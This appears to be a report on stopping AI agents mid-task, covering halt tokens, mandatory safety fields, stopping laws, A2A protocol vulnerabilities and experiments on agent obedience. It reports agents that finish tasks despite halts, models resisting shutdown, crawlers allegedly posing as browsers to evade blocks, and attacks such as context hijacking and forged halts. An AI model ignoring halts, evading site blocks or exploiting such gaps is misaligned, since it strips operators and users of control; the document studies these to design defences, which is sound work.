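Checking every call is much more effective but creates more work. In 300 seconds the agent makes 600 calls, so the authorization server must answer 600 queries instead of handling one renewal. If that server fails, the marketplace must either turn away every agent or accept revoked tokens. The marketplace could reduce the load by downloading the revocation list every 30 seconds and checking calls against its own copy. This would also hide individual calls from the authorization server, but the agent could make up to 60 more calls after the halt.

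The 50-call token follows an idea in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that Parakhin (2026) develops and simulates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. An agent has to obtain a new token after a fixed number of calls, so a faster agent reaches the limit sooner. In a simulation with 100 calls per unit of time, 6,000 unauthorised calls followed revocation when tokens lasted 60 units of time, compared with 50 when tokens expired after 50 calls. These results match Parakhin's formulas exactly because the simulation has the same rules built in, so they confirm the arithmetic but aren't evidence about real systems.

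His proof also assumes that the count is correct. An adversarial agent won't count its own calls honestly, so the servers have to count them. If the agent can present the same token to ten servers that don't share a counter, it gets 500 calls instead of 50. A shared counter fixes this, but servers have to consult it on every call, which removes much of the advantage over a revocation list. Call limits therefore work best when only one server accepts the token. In a chain of agents, each token has its own limit, so the total number of allowed calls also grows with the number of agents.

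At 100 calls a second, the grace period accounts for most of the calls in the last two rows. An operator could set the grace period as a number of calls, such as 20 for cleanup, so that a fast agent would get no more calls than a slow one.

The number of calls is also only a rough measure of harm. A web search agent can do little damage in 620 calls, whereas a shopping agent can spend the buyer's money in one. Dividing the agent's permissions would be better. When the halt goes out, the operator could immediately revoke the right to pay and leave the agent a token that works only for cancelling reservations and requesting refunds. The agent could then use the grace period to stop in an orderly way, but not to spend more money. For an agent that an attacker may control, the operator can skip the grace period.

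### The CRP safety header

A declared limit and its enforcement can also travel together. Vidiniotis (2026), in *Context Relay Protocol (CRP)*, an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 26 November 2026, proposes a header in which a client declares its safety rules and a gateway enforces them. The gateway stands between the client and the language model and examines each response before passing it on. A simple policy looks like this:

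```
CRP-Safety-Policy: default-src context; halt-on CRITICAL; warn-on HIGH
```

The first rule restricts factual claims to information supplied in the session or stored by the system. The gateway applies the other two by analysing the response in 13 stages and rating the risk that the model made something up. The client receives an error with the reason for the halt if the risk is critical, or the response with a warning if the risk is high.

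The model for this is Content Security Policy, which websites use to give browsers a list of allowed script sources. If an attacker inserts a reference to a malicious script, the browser won't load it from a source that isn't on the list. The site declares the rule and the browser enforces it, so enforcement doesn't depend on the script. CRP assigns the browser's role to the gateway.

Vidiniotis fixes some weaknesses of ordinary safety fields. The gateway MUST reject a malformed policy, so a misplaced comma doesn't remove the protection. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's policy must be at least as strict as the first's, and the gateway refuses requests that would relax it. This rule resembles the delegation monotonicity that Zheng and Zhang found missing from existing protocols. Operators can start in a report-only mode, which records violations without blocking anything,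 to find out how many useful responses a strict policy would block.

The halt is narrower than the buyer needs, though. It responds to invented facts and has no rule about money, so an accurate order for a 2,000-euro bicycle could pass. The user also has to wait while the gateway reads every response in full.

The policy doesn't apply to traffic that bypasses the gateway. Unlike a script, which can't choose to run in a different browser, an agent with its own access key can call the language model directly. Nobody then evaluates or blocks the response or reports a violation, and the draft has no rule for this case. The strictness rule has a similar gap, because the gateway finds the first agent's policy by reading a header that names the parent session. If the second agent omitted that header, its request would presumably look like the start of a new task with no policy to inherit.

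An operator can close the direct route by giving the model's access key only to the gateway, or by configuring a firewall to block all other connections to the model. The buyer could do this for her own agent but not for the marketplace's, and a CRP header in the marketplace's messages wouldn't prove that the marketplace had done it.

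## The case for making safety fields mandatory

The buyer can't put a gateway in front of the marketplace's agent, so she depends on the marketplace to build a halt function and use it. Supporters of mandatory fields want a rule that requires the marketplace to do both. They argue that optional protection tends to be missing where people need it most, and that once everyone has to send a field, the other side can learn something from its absence.

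### Who skips optional protection

A halt function costs the marketplace money and mostly benefits the buyer. Suppose customers would cancel one order in 20 if they could, and the marketplace earns 15 euros per sale. Honouring halts costs it an average of 75 cents per order, on top of the work of writing and testing the code. A rival without a halt function keeps the 75 cents and can charge less. If every marketplace has to accept halts, that advantage disappears.

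The marketplaces that skip the option are also probably riskier than average. One that plans to ignore halts has no reason to offer them. A small firm without security staff will probably leave out anything optional, and its agent may well be the most likely to malfunction. The evidence for this pattern is indirect. Yao and colleagues found missing approval steps, which shows that many developers skip an optional safeguard, but not that the riskiest developers skip it most often.

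*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, points out that the specification states critical security controls as SHOULD or MAY. One optional item is the signature on the agent card, which is the protocol's only means of verifying an agent's identity when another agent first discovers it.

### What a missing halt field tells the buyer

Suppose the marketplace's agent accepts an order with a short reply, in the same invented notation as the buyer's first message:

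```json
{"taskId": "bike-7", "accepted": true, "haltable": true}
```

If the last field is optional, a reply without it means very little, because the marketplace may have no halt function, have one but not advertise it, or run older software. If the field is mandatory and almost every honest marketplace sends it, a reply without it is a reason to be suspicious.

Bayes' rule shows how suspicious the buyer should be:

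$$\frac{P(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{missing})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{missing})} = \frac{P(\text{dishonest})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{m_d}{m_h}$$

Here *m*<sub>d</sub> is the share of dishonest marketplaces that omit the field, and *m*<sub>h</sub> is the share of honest ones that do. In the table, one marketplace in ten is dishonest, meaning it intends to ignore halts. All the numbers are invented.

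| Situation | Honest marketplaces that omit the field | Dishonest marketplaces that omit it | Chance that one omitting it is dishonest | Chance that one sending it is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 70% | 90% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Mandatory | 2% | 90% | 83% | 1.1% |
| Mandatory, and dishonest marketplaces have adapted | 2% | 5% | 22% | 9.7% |

The dishonest marketplaces behave the same way in the first two rows. The missing field becomes suspicious in the second because honest marketplaces have stopped omitting it. Writing MUST in the protocol isn't enough to cause this, because honest marketplaces also have to comply. If 40 percent of them ignored the requirement, the 83 percent would fall to 20 percent.

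The argument is weakest in the third row. A dishonest marketplace can easily write `true`, so most will learn to do it, and a missing field will then mainly indicate carelessness. The mandate also means that buyers learn almost nothing from seeing the field, because sending it set a marketplace apart only while it was optional.

Supporters can reply that the mandate still forces the dishonest marketplace to lie. If the field were optional, the marketplace could omit it and later say that it never offered halts. If it instead signs a reply promising halts, and later signs a receipt for a halt it ignored, the two signed messages are evidence against it, though they matter only if somebody can impose a penalty.

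### From a MUST to a legal duty

A specification, a tester, a trading partner, a gatekeeper and a government can all require a field, each with more power to enforce the requirement than the one before. A gatekeeper is a party that so many others depend on that its refusal to deal with an endpoint changes the endpoint's behavior.

| Means of compulsion | Careless endpoint | Self-interested endpoint | Adversarial endpoint |
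|---|---|---|---|
| MUST in the specification | Complies if its developers read the rule and implement it correctly | Ignores it when ignoring it pays | Ignores it |
| Conformance test | Learns which code is missing or broken | Passes, then may behave differently with customers | Cheats, or never takes the test |
| Refusal by peers | Fails at the first connection, so its developers notice | Sends the field once lost trade costs more than compliance | Sends a false field |
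| Refusal by gatekeepers | Has to fix the fault to stay in business | Complies with whatever the gatekeeper can check | Needs a new identity or another route |
| Legal duty | Has a reason to pay for testing in advance | Complies when the expected penalty exceeds the gain | May be anonymous or abroad, though the law can reach companies it relies on |

A MUST does little by itself to make endpoints comply, but stronger measures depend on its being clearly worded. Nobody can find a marketplace non-compliant for continuing with a purchase after a halt if the specification lets the marketplace decide which purchases "cannot be cancelled".

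A conformance test for a halt field would place trial orders and halt them at awkward moments, such as just before the charge or between the charge and the courier booking. The tester would then check the bank statement as well as the agent's reply. This would catch most carelessly built endpoints. A self-interested operator can program its endpoint to detect the test and comply only while it lasts, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars in emissions tests.

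Peers can make the field a condition of doing business. MCP servers already have to reject requests that lack a version number, and A2A lets an agent mark an extension as required. The buyer's agent could likewise refuse to order from any marketplace whose reply lacks `haltable`. If halts stop one order in 20, a marketplace that offers them gives up 5 percent of its commissions. If it doesn't offer them, it loses every buyer who insists on them. Leaving aside the cost of the code, offering halts is therefore more profitable once more than 5 percent of buyers insist. But a marketplace that sends `true` and ignores the halts keeps all its customers and commissions, at least until they notice.

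Each buyer who insists on safety fields also gives up some sellers, so she may prefer to leave that to other buyers. A gatekeeper removes this problem by refusing noncompliant sellers on everyone's behalf. If the main payment networks declined to serve marketplaces that failed a halt test, few marketplaces would risk failing. An adversarial agent could still register under a new name or ask for payment by another route, but both take effort.

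Gatekeepers that cooperate voluntarily can stop cooperating. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A law could force them, and could also require peers to refuse and vendors to test, which is why legal duty belongs at the top of the scale. But nobody can collect a fine from an anonymous thief, so in that case a bank declining the charge is more effective.

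### Stopping duties in existing law

Few laws so far require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, international declarations, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stopping requirement, meaning a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the capacity to halt. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, target an AI system in operation. The other four provide for measures against a service or its use, such as suspending the service. None of the forty fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

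"Seven of forty" somewhat understates what the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks, which are mostly voluntary. Counting the chatbot laws once and including only national and regional instruments gives seven of 16. The gap in coordination and restart remains however the instruments are counted.

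The best-known provision, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them intervene or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The company that provides the system has to build this in, and the company that uses it assigns the overseers. Neither public authorities nor customers may press the button. The Act doesn't define a safe state, which for a half-finished bicycle purchase might mean a refund, a completed order or a frozen one.

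The duty is not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). An agent that sells bicycles would probably not count as high-risk.

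California comes closest to penalising a missing safety field. Its AI Transparency Act, in effect since August 2026, requires providers of certain generative AI systems to include provenance disclosures in their output. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified a system so that it can no longer include the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The licensee loses the licence because the system can no longer make the disclosure, so nobody has to show that a particular message was deceptive.

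South Korea and Vietnam give public authorities more direct powers. The head of any central Korean agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no body coordinates its use. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and also lets the competent agencies require a suspension or recall.

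The missing rules on restarting mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the jailbreak that had prompted the order. The government relied on export-control powers, and no stopping law specified what Anthropic had to prove before it could switch the models back on.

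### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest American AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut a system down would also count as a serious incident.

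The bill also deals with false confirmations. A company must confirm that it has carried out an order, and the Secretary must then verify this through an audit, technical data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Under A2A, by contrast, "canceled" is only what the remote agent reports. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders.

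The duty would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and only if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Most marketplaces would not be covered, and the bicycle buyer would gain no right to halt anything. The bill might also not have covered the event that prompted it. Two days before its introduction, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

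Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In October, PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, an unofficial tracking page, listed 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), expects AI legislation to be hard to pass, partly because President Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry.

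Critics object to the idea of a mandate as well as to its details. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and stop there instead of competing to be safer. This is most plausible where companies already do more than the law would require. The objection is weaker for halt functions, which many endpoints lack, and a marketplace that had to accept halts could still compete by offering faster refunds.

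### A2ABreak and the harm that compliant agents can do

The main technical objection is that an agent can follow every rule in a protocol and still do harm. Lotfi and colleagues looked for ways to do this under version 1.0.0 of A2A. They used language models to break the specification into 929 statements and checked these against the original text. They then used the statements that described a change of state to build a finite-state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. It maps every stage an exchange can be in and every event that moves it between them.

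A language model then searched the map for missing checks. An attack counted as a vulnerability only if it remained possible even when every party followed every MUST and SHOULD and switched on every optional safeguard.

Five searches produced 17 different candidates. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack, and found one duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 were correct, a precision of 73.3 percent. The reviewers had also built the tool, so an independent review might give a different figure. The researchers also report an F1 score of 84.6 percent, which combines precision with the share of real vulnerabilities found. At that precision, the score is only possible if the tool missed nothing, but reviewing only the tool's own candidates cannot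 show that.

Three of the vulnerabilities would affect the bicycle purchase directly:

- *Shared conversations.* A2A gives related tasks a common context ID but doesn't record who owns it. Another customer who knows the buyer's ID can add a task to her conversation and receive answers that draw on her earlier approvals.
- *Lost identity.* If the courier's agent needs a further authorisation, its request travels back through the marketplace without saying who made it. The buyer can't tell whom she is authorising, and a dishonest marketplace could keep the credential and reuse it.
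- *Unproven skills.* An agent can sign a card that lists skills it doesn't have.

The list also includes a problem with stopping, since A2A sets no time limit on a task waiting for more input or a new authorisation.

The researchers discarded every attack that an existing A2A safeguard would have prevented, so all 11 remaining attacks work with the protocol's optional safeguards switched on. This doesn't show that making those safeguards mandatory would achieve nothing, and the study doesn't measure how many attacks mandatory card signing would stop. It does show that the current list of safeguards is incomplete, and most of the fixes it proposes are new requirements. For example, a server would have to reject a message that uses somebody else's context, and a request for authorisation would have to carry a signed record of where it came from.

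Lotfi and colleagues also built formal models of these three vulnerabilities and checked them by computer. In the models, each attack succeeded against A2A's existing protections but failed when the proposed addition was included. This is good evidence that the requirements would close the gaps if everyone implemented them correctly. The researchers leave the effect on existing software to future work.

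Under their remedy for unproven skills, an agent MAY use a new field to attach a statement from an independent party that vouches for a skill, but a client MUST verify such a statement before it delegates a sensitive task. Only agents that want sensitive work therefore have to send the field. Halts could follow the same pattern. A marketplace could omit `haltable` when it only searches for prices, but the buyer's agent would have to refuse any order that spends money if the field were missing.

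Even then, it is much easier to check that an agent sent a field than that it acted on it. A2A deliberately hides an agent's internal workings from its partners, and the researchers acknowledge that vouching for an agent's skill doesn't show how the agent behaves when it runs. The buyer's agent can reject a reply without `haltable`, but it can't see whether the marketplace stops, so a mandatory halt still needs to be backed by an audit or a payment limit.

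## How often agents and crawlers obey voluntary signals

Even if every protocol required a halt field, the marketplace's agent would still have to carry out the stop, so voluntary and mandatory safety fields both depend on how often agents obey. The best experimental evidence comes from a single researcher, who found that most of the language models tested left a server when asked at login, but most kept working when a halt arrived mid-task. Much more data exists on web crawlers and robots.txt, although companies with something to sell collected most of it.

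### Asking agents to leave at login

Munirathinam's Recuse Signal has four directives for agents. *Deny* is a request to leave, *throttle* is a request to proceed slowly, and *warn* is a request to acknowledge a notice and carry on. A server shows these three at login and sends the fourth, *halt*, to an agent that is already working.

The experiments used SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer and type commands. In the main login experiment, the disk-space check, each of the five models did 20 runs under each of the three directives and 20 with no signal as a control, for a total of 400. The login text, or banner, changed only in its directive, so the rest of the wording can't explain differences between deny and warn.

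| Model | Deny: withdrew | Throttle: proceeded | Warn: proceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of 3 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Llama's figures include only the runs in which it registered the banner. In most of its other runs, it produced garbled output and never connected, so Munirathinam leaves Llama out of the overall rate. The remaining four models obeyed deny in 66 of 80 runs, or 82.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 72 to 90).

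The models responded to the directive itself, not just to an official-looking notice. No model withdrew in the 176 throttle and warn runs where it registered the banner.

The throttle signal had no measurable effect. No model stated an intention to slow down, and the models ran about as many commands as they did without a signal. But the task left almost nothing to slow down. Gemini needed a single command in 19 of 20 runs, with or without the throttle. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent that makes thousands of requests would respond.

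No model passed a warning on to its operator in 100 runs. Llama didn't detect the banner in 12 of them, so 0 of 88 is a fairer count. If the marketplace used a warn message to say that orders become final after payment, the buyer's agent would probably place the order without passing the warning on to her.

In a smaller experiment where the agents' instructions included a claim of authorisation, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all five. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, withdrew in both runs, on the grounds that the server's own notice carried more authority than a claim in its instructions. This makes it harder to use a false authorisation to get an agent to ignore a deny notice, but an agent with real permission would also withdraw.

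### Stopping a task that has already begun

To test the halt, Munirathinam gave agents the longer job of reporting a server's disk use, memory, load and busiest processes, which usually takes four commands. After the first or second command, a halt appeared either at the end of the command's output, where a server can put it, or in a new message in the conversation, where a model normally finds its instructions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did 20 runs with each placement and 20 with no halt.

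Neither model stopped in any of the 40 runs with a halt. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. A second experiment also put the halt in the command output and compared GPT-4o-mini with Gemini.

| Model | Where the halt appeared | Mentioned the halt | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
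| GPT-4o-mini, second experiment | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Gemini completed the job in all ten of its runs without a halt, so its 16 stops weren't simply cases of finishing early.

In the second row, noticing the signal did not lead agents to obey it. The signal's placement largely explains whether they noticed it. An agent reads command output for the numbers it needs, and Munirathinam thinks the two OpenAI models treated the extra lines as noise. Safety training may also contribute. Developers teach models to distrust instructions in tool output because attackers plant them there, and a genuine halt signal looks much like a planted one.

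Moving the halt into the conversation made the models mention it, but the halt then conflicted with the original task. The OpenAI models tended to finish the job, write their summary and only then report that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology. Munirathinam attributes this to a drive to complete tasks. An agent has no unfinished work at login, so leaving is easier. Gemini's result suggests that a model can also put the halt ahead of the task, and that model training and agent design matter more here than the format of the message.

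With two harmless commands left, a model may have been winding down rather than defying anyone. The experiment counts both as disobedience, in line with the Recuse rule on unfinished tasks. The distinction also wouldn't help the bicycle buyer, because an agent that finishes first and mentions the halt afterwards has already spent her 150 euros. In other tests, some models have actively resisted being shut down.

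### The interceptor that stopped 120 of 120 runs

Munirathinam then had the harness stop the agent instead of relying on the model to stop. An interceptor, a short piece of ordinary code, scans every tool result for the line that marks a halt. When it finds one, it ends the loop in which the harness calls the model.

The test used a mock task and six models, including the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model did 20 runs with the interceptor, 20 without it and 10 with no halt. Without the interceptor, the models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs, or 23 percent. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100. With the interceptor, all 120 runs stopped.

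The code's design guaranteed the result of 120 out of 120. Once the code finds the halt, nothing the model produces can keep the loop going, so a lower result would have meant a bug. The test does show that the code could handle tool calls from six real models and didn't end any of the 60 runs that had no halt. But because the models had no choice about stopping, the test isn't evidence of how agents behave, and its 100 percent shouldn't be compared with the 23 percent as a rate of obedience.

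The buyer can install an interceptor in her own agent's harness but not in the marketplace's. The interceptor ends the loop immediately, so the agent can't first bring a half-finished order to a safe state.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

The experiments are a pilot by one author, who also designed the signal. All the login runs and the four-command halt runs used the same server and short, harmless tasks. Most of the models are now old, and Claude Sonnet 5 appears only in the mock task.

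The samples are small enough to mislead. GPT-4o obeyed deny in five of five runs in the first experiment, but in only 15 of 20 in the larger one. Zero stops in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 17 percent. An automated rubric classified the login transcripts, and a person checked 30 of them. An early version of the halt study's scoring searched for the word "recuse", which was also in the name of the test account, so it wrongly counted a model as mentioning a halt. Munirathinam caught the error because no halt had been sent in that run, and has released the logs so that others can look for more.

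Harmless tasks could bias the results in either direction. A model might take a halt more seriously when money is involved. But a marketplace could easily instruct its agent to complete every sale it can, and nobody in these experiments told a model to resist.

The averages also weight each model equally, but real traffic isn't split evenly among models. On the mock task, Gemini stopped every time and the others stopped 8 percent of the time. If half of all agents ran on Gemini, the overall rate would be 54 percent. If one in 20 did, it would be 13 percent. The buyer usually won't know which model the marketplace uses, and the marketplace can switch models without telling her.

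Still, the gap in obedience between login and mid-task matters. Suppose again that adversarial endpoints cause a fifth of all harm and never obey. If the other endpoints obey a signal 82.5 percent of the time, as at login, it can prevent up to 66 percent of the harm. If they obey 23 percent of the time, as in mid-task, the limit is about 19 percent. The buyer needs agents to stop when asked, but the evidence that asking works is much weaker for stopping than for staying out.

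### What companies say about robots.txt

A crawler usually doesn't use a language model to decide whether to obey robots.txt. Its operator makes that decision once, in code, for every site it visits. Ignoring the file is therefore more likely to be a business decision than an oversight, so compliance with robots.txt is a useful test of how self-interested endpoints treat voluntary signals.

Munirathinam cites a large-scale 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues found that scrapers respect robots.txt directives selectively. Whether a bot obeys one directive therefore does not reliably predict whether it will obey another.

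*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviews what developers say publicly about 30 widely used agents. For six of them, the developer explicitly states that its crawlers respect robots.txt. For 16, there is no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent accesses websites. The researchers read documents and didn't test behaviour, so these figures don't show how many agents obey robots.txt. A developer can obey the file without saying so, or say that it obeys when it doesn't.

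According to the index, developers document a way for users to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others act autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent at once. These controls are for an agent's own user, not for a customer such as the bicycle buyer.

### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025) describes a test run after customers complained that Perplexity could still read their sites, even though they had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots, blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers, and then asked Perplexity questions about the sites. Perplexity answered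 with details of their contents.

According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity switched to one that identified itself as the Chrome browser and rotated through IP addresses outside its published range. Cloudflare reported 3 to 6 million requests a day from this undeclared crawler, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. Cloudflare also tested ChatGPT in the same way, whose page-fetching bot, ChatGPT-User, read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

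Perplexity replied that its assistant isn't crawling when it fetches a page because a user has asked about it. It also accused Cloudflare of mistaking up to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that provides web browsers for AI agents, for Perplexity's own traffic, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase and suggested that Cloudflare may have wanted publicity, PC Gamer reported.

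Both companies have money at stake. Cloudflare sells bot blocking, and Perplexity's product is worse when it can't read a page. If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's traffic estimate is far too high. But that wouldn't explain how Perplexity knew what was on the test sites. As Fast Company Middle East pointed out, Perplexity didn't deny bypassing robots.txt and argued instead that a bot acting for a person should have the same access as that person.

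That argument deserves some sympathy, because each of Cloudflare's tests began with a user's question, and a person with a browser could have opened the page. But it is only a reason to ignore robots.txt, not to pose as Chrome after a site has blocked you. The two companies still disagree about whether Perplexity did that. Cloudflare's account is hard to check because it didn't say how many domains or questions it tested.

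Other companies have since adopted Perplexity's position on user requests. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI removed its commitment to robots.txt for ChatGPT-User from its documentation on 9 December 2025, and that Google's documentation for a similar fetcher, published in March 2026, says such fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect it. Cloudflare had held up ChatGPT-User as a good example in August, only four months before OpenAI removed the commitment, so a test of obedience can go out of date as soon as the operator changes its policy.

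### Traffic counts and their missing denominator

The most widely quoted counts come from TollBit, which sells websites a paywall for bots and sells AI companies licensed access to content. It benefits when publishers believe robots.txt doesn't work.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 3.3 percent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26 percent in the second quarter of 2025. According to Digiday, TollBit's figures for the last quarter of 2025 were 30 percent overall and 42 percent for ChatGPT-User. Most of that quarter came before OpenAI changed its documentation, so the new wording can't explain the whole figure.

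TollBit found that about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites in the first half of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (2026). The 30 percent figure for 2025 is a share of all AI scraping, so the two figures don't show that bypassing has halved. ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files.

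The sample consists of TollBit's own customers: 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026). Bots ignored robots.txt nearly three times as often at the median European site as at the median North American one. A researcher quoted in the article suggests the mix of customers may explain some of the regional differences.

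Counts based on server logs can't give the rate at which bots obey disallow lines, because obeying one means not requesting the page, which leaves the server nothing to log. The bypass share compares disobedient requests with all the requests that bots made, but it leaves out the ones they skipped because of a disallow line.

Let *d* be the share of the pages a bot would like to fetch that are disallowed, and let *o* be the share of those that it leaves alone. The bypass share *b* is then:

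$$b = \frac{d\,(1-o)}{1-d\,o}$$

TollBit's 30 percent is compatible with very different values of *o*:

| Share of wanted pages that are disallowed (*d*) | Obedience that produces a 30 percent bypass share (*o*) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 95% |

The bypass share can also rise while obedience stays the same, because more sites add disallow lines. Few sites have named new bots yet, so these bots have few rules to break, and PPC Land rightly warns that a low count may reflect obscurity rather than good behaviour.

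Server logs also miss bots that pass for people. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents explicitly use browser-like names and household or local internet connections. TollBit counts only the bots it can identify, which may well be better behaved than the rest.

The counts show that bots often fetch pages they were asked not to fetch, and that some large companies now do so as a matter of policy, but they don't measure how often bots obey.

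### A test that would settle the question

For robots.txt, a researcher could create matching pages and disallow a random half of them. The researcher would ask each assistant the same questions about both halves and compare how often it opened the pages:

$$o = 1-\frac{\text{share of disallowed pages opened}}{\text{share of allowed pages opened}}$$

If an assistant opened 80 percent of the allowed pages and 20 percent of the disallowed ones, its obedience would be 75 percent, because it would have opened disallowed pages at a quarter of the rate of allowed ones. Server logs lack the baseline rate that the allowed pages provide. Each page would need content found nowhere else, so that a correct answer about it would reveal a visit even if the bot had posed as a browser.

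A test of whether agents obey halts should use current products in their own harnesses, and a task in which the operator loses something if the agent stops. A researcher could place several hundred small orders through shopping agents and send halts to a random half at random moments, some before the charge and some just after it. The researcher should record what the bank statement shows, whether the agent acknowledged the halt, and whether it left the order in a safe state. The operators shouldn't know which orders belong to the test. Measuring a rate to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 385 halted orders per product. With 20 runs, the margin can be 22 points.

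The researcher would then weight each product by how much people use it, and repeat the test often. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 percent in a year, according to HUMAN, a security company (Fortune, 2026), so last year's weights would be of little use. If the main shopping agents stopped in nearly all of these orders, a voluntary halt would be worth relying on for small purchases. If they stopped in only a quarter, the halt would mostly serve as a record of what the buyer asked for, and her bank would have to stop the orders.

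## Forged halt and quota fields

Anyone who can fake a halt can stop an agent that always obeys halts. For example, if two people want the same used bicycle, the second buyer could send the marketplace's agent a fake halt in the first buyer's name. An obedient agent would cancel the first order and put the bicycle back on sale, while an agent with no code for halts would complete the order. Quota fields can be forged in the same way. If someone falsely tells the buyer's agent that it has used up today's requests, an agent that respects reported limits will stop sending requests until tomorrow.

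The more faithfully an endpoint obeys these fields, the more exposed it is to forgeries. The models that ignored Munirathinam's halts would presumably ignore forged ones too, while the interceptor that stopped every run would be easy to stop with a forgery. Munirathinam sent no forged halts, so those experiments don't show how agents would respond to one. Older network protocols, however, have a long record of forged stop requests sent to machines that obey them.

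### Forged TCP resets

TCP's halt message is the reset packet, which a computer sends when it receives traffic for a connection it considers closed. The software at the other end normally closes its side at once. The receiver's only evidence that a reset is genuine is that it has the right addresses and port numbers and a plausible sequence number (a running count of the bytes sent).

Around May 2007, Comcast, then the second-largest internet provider in the United States, began forging resets to disrupt its customers' file sharing. Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recorded the traffic at both ends of a connection. Each computer received several resets that appeared to come from the other, though neither had sent any. Until Comcast adjusted it, the equipment reportedly also disrupted Lotus Notes, an office program.

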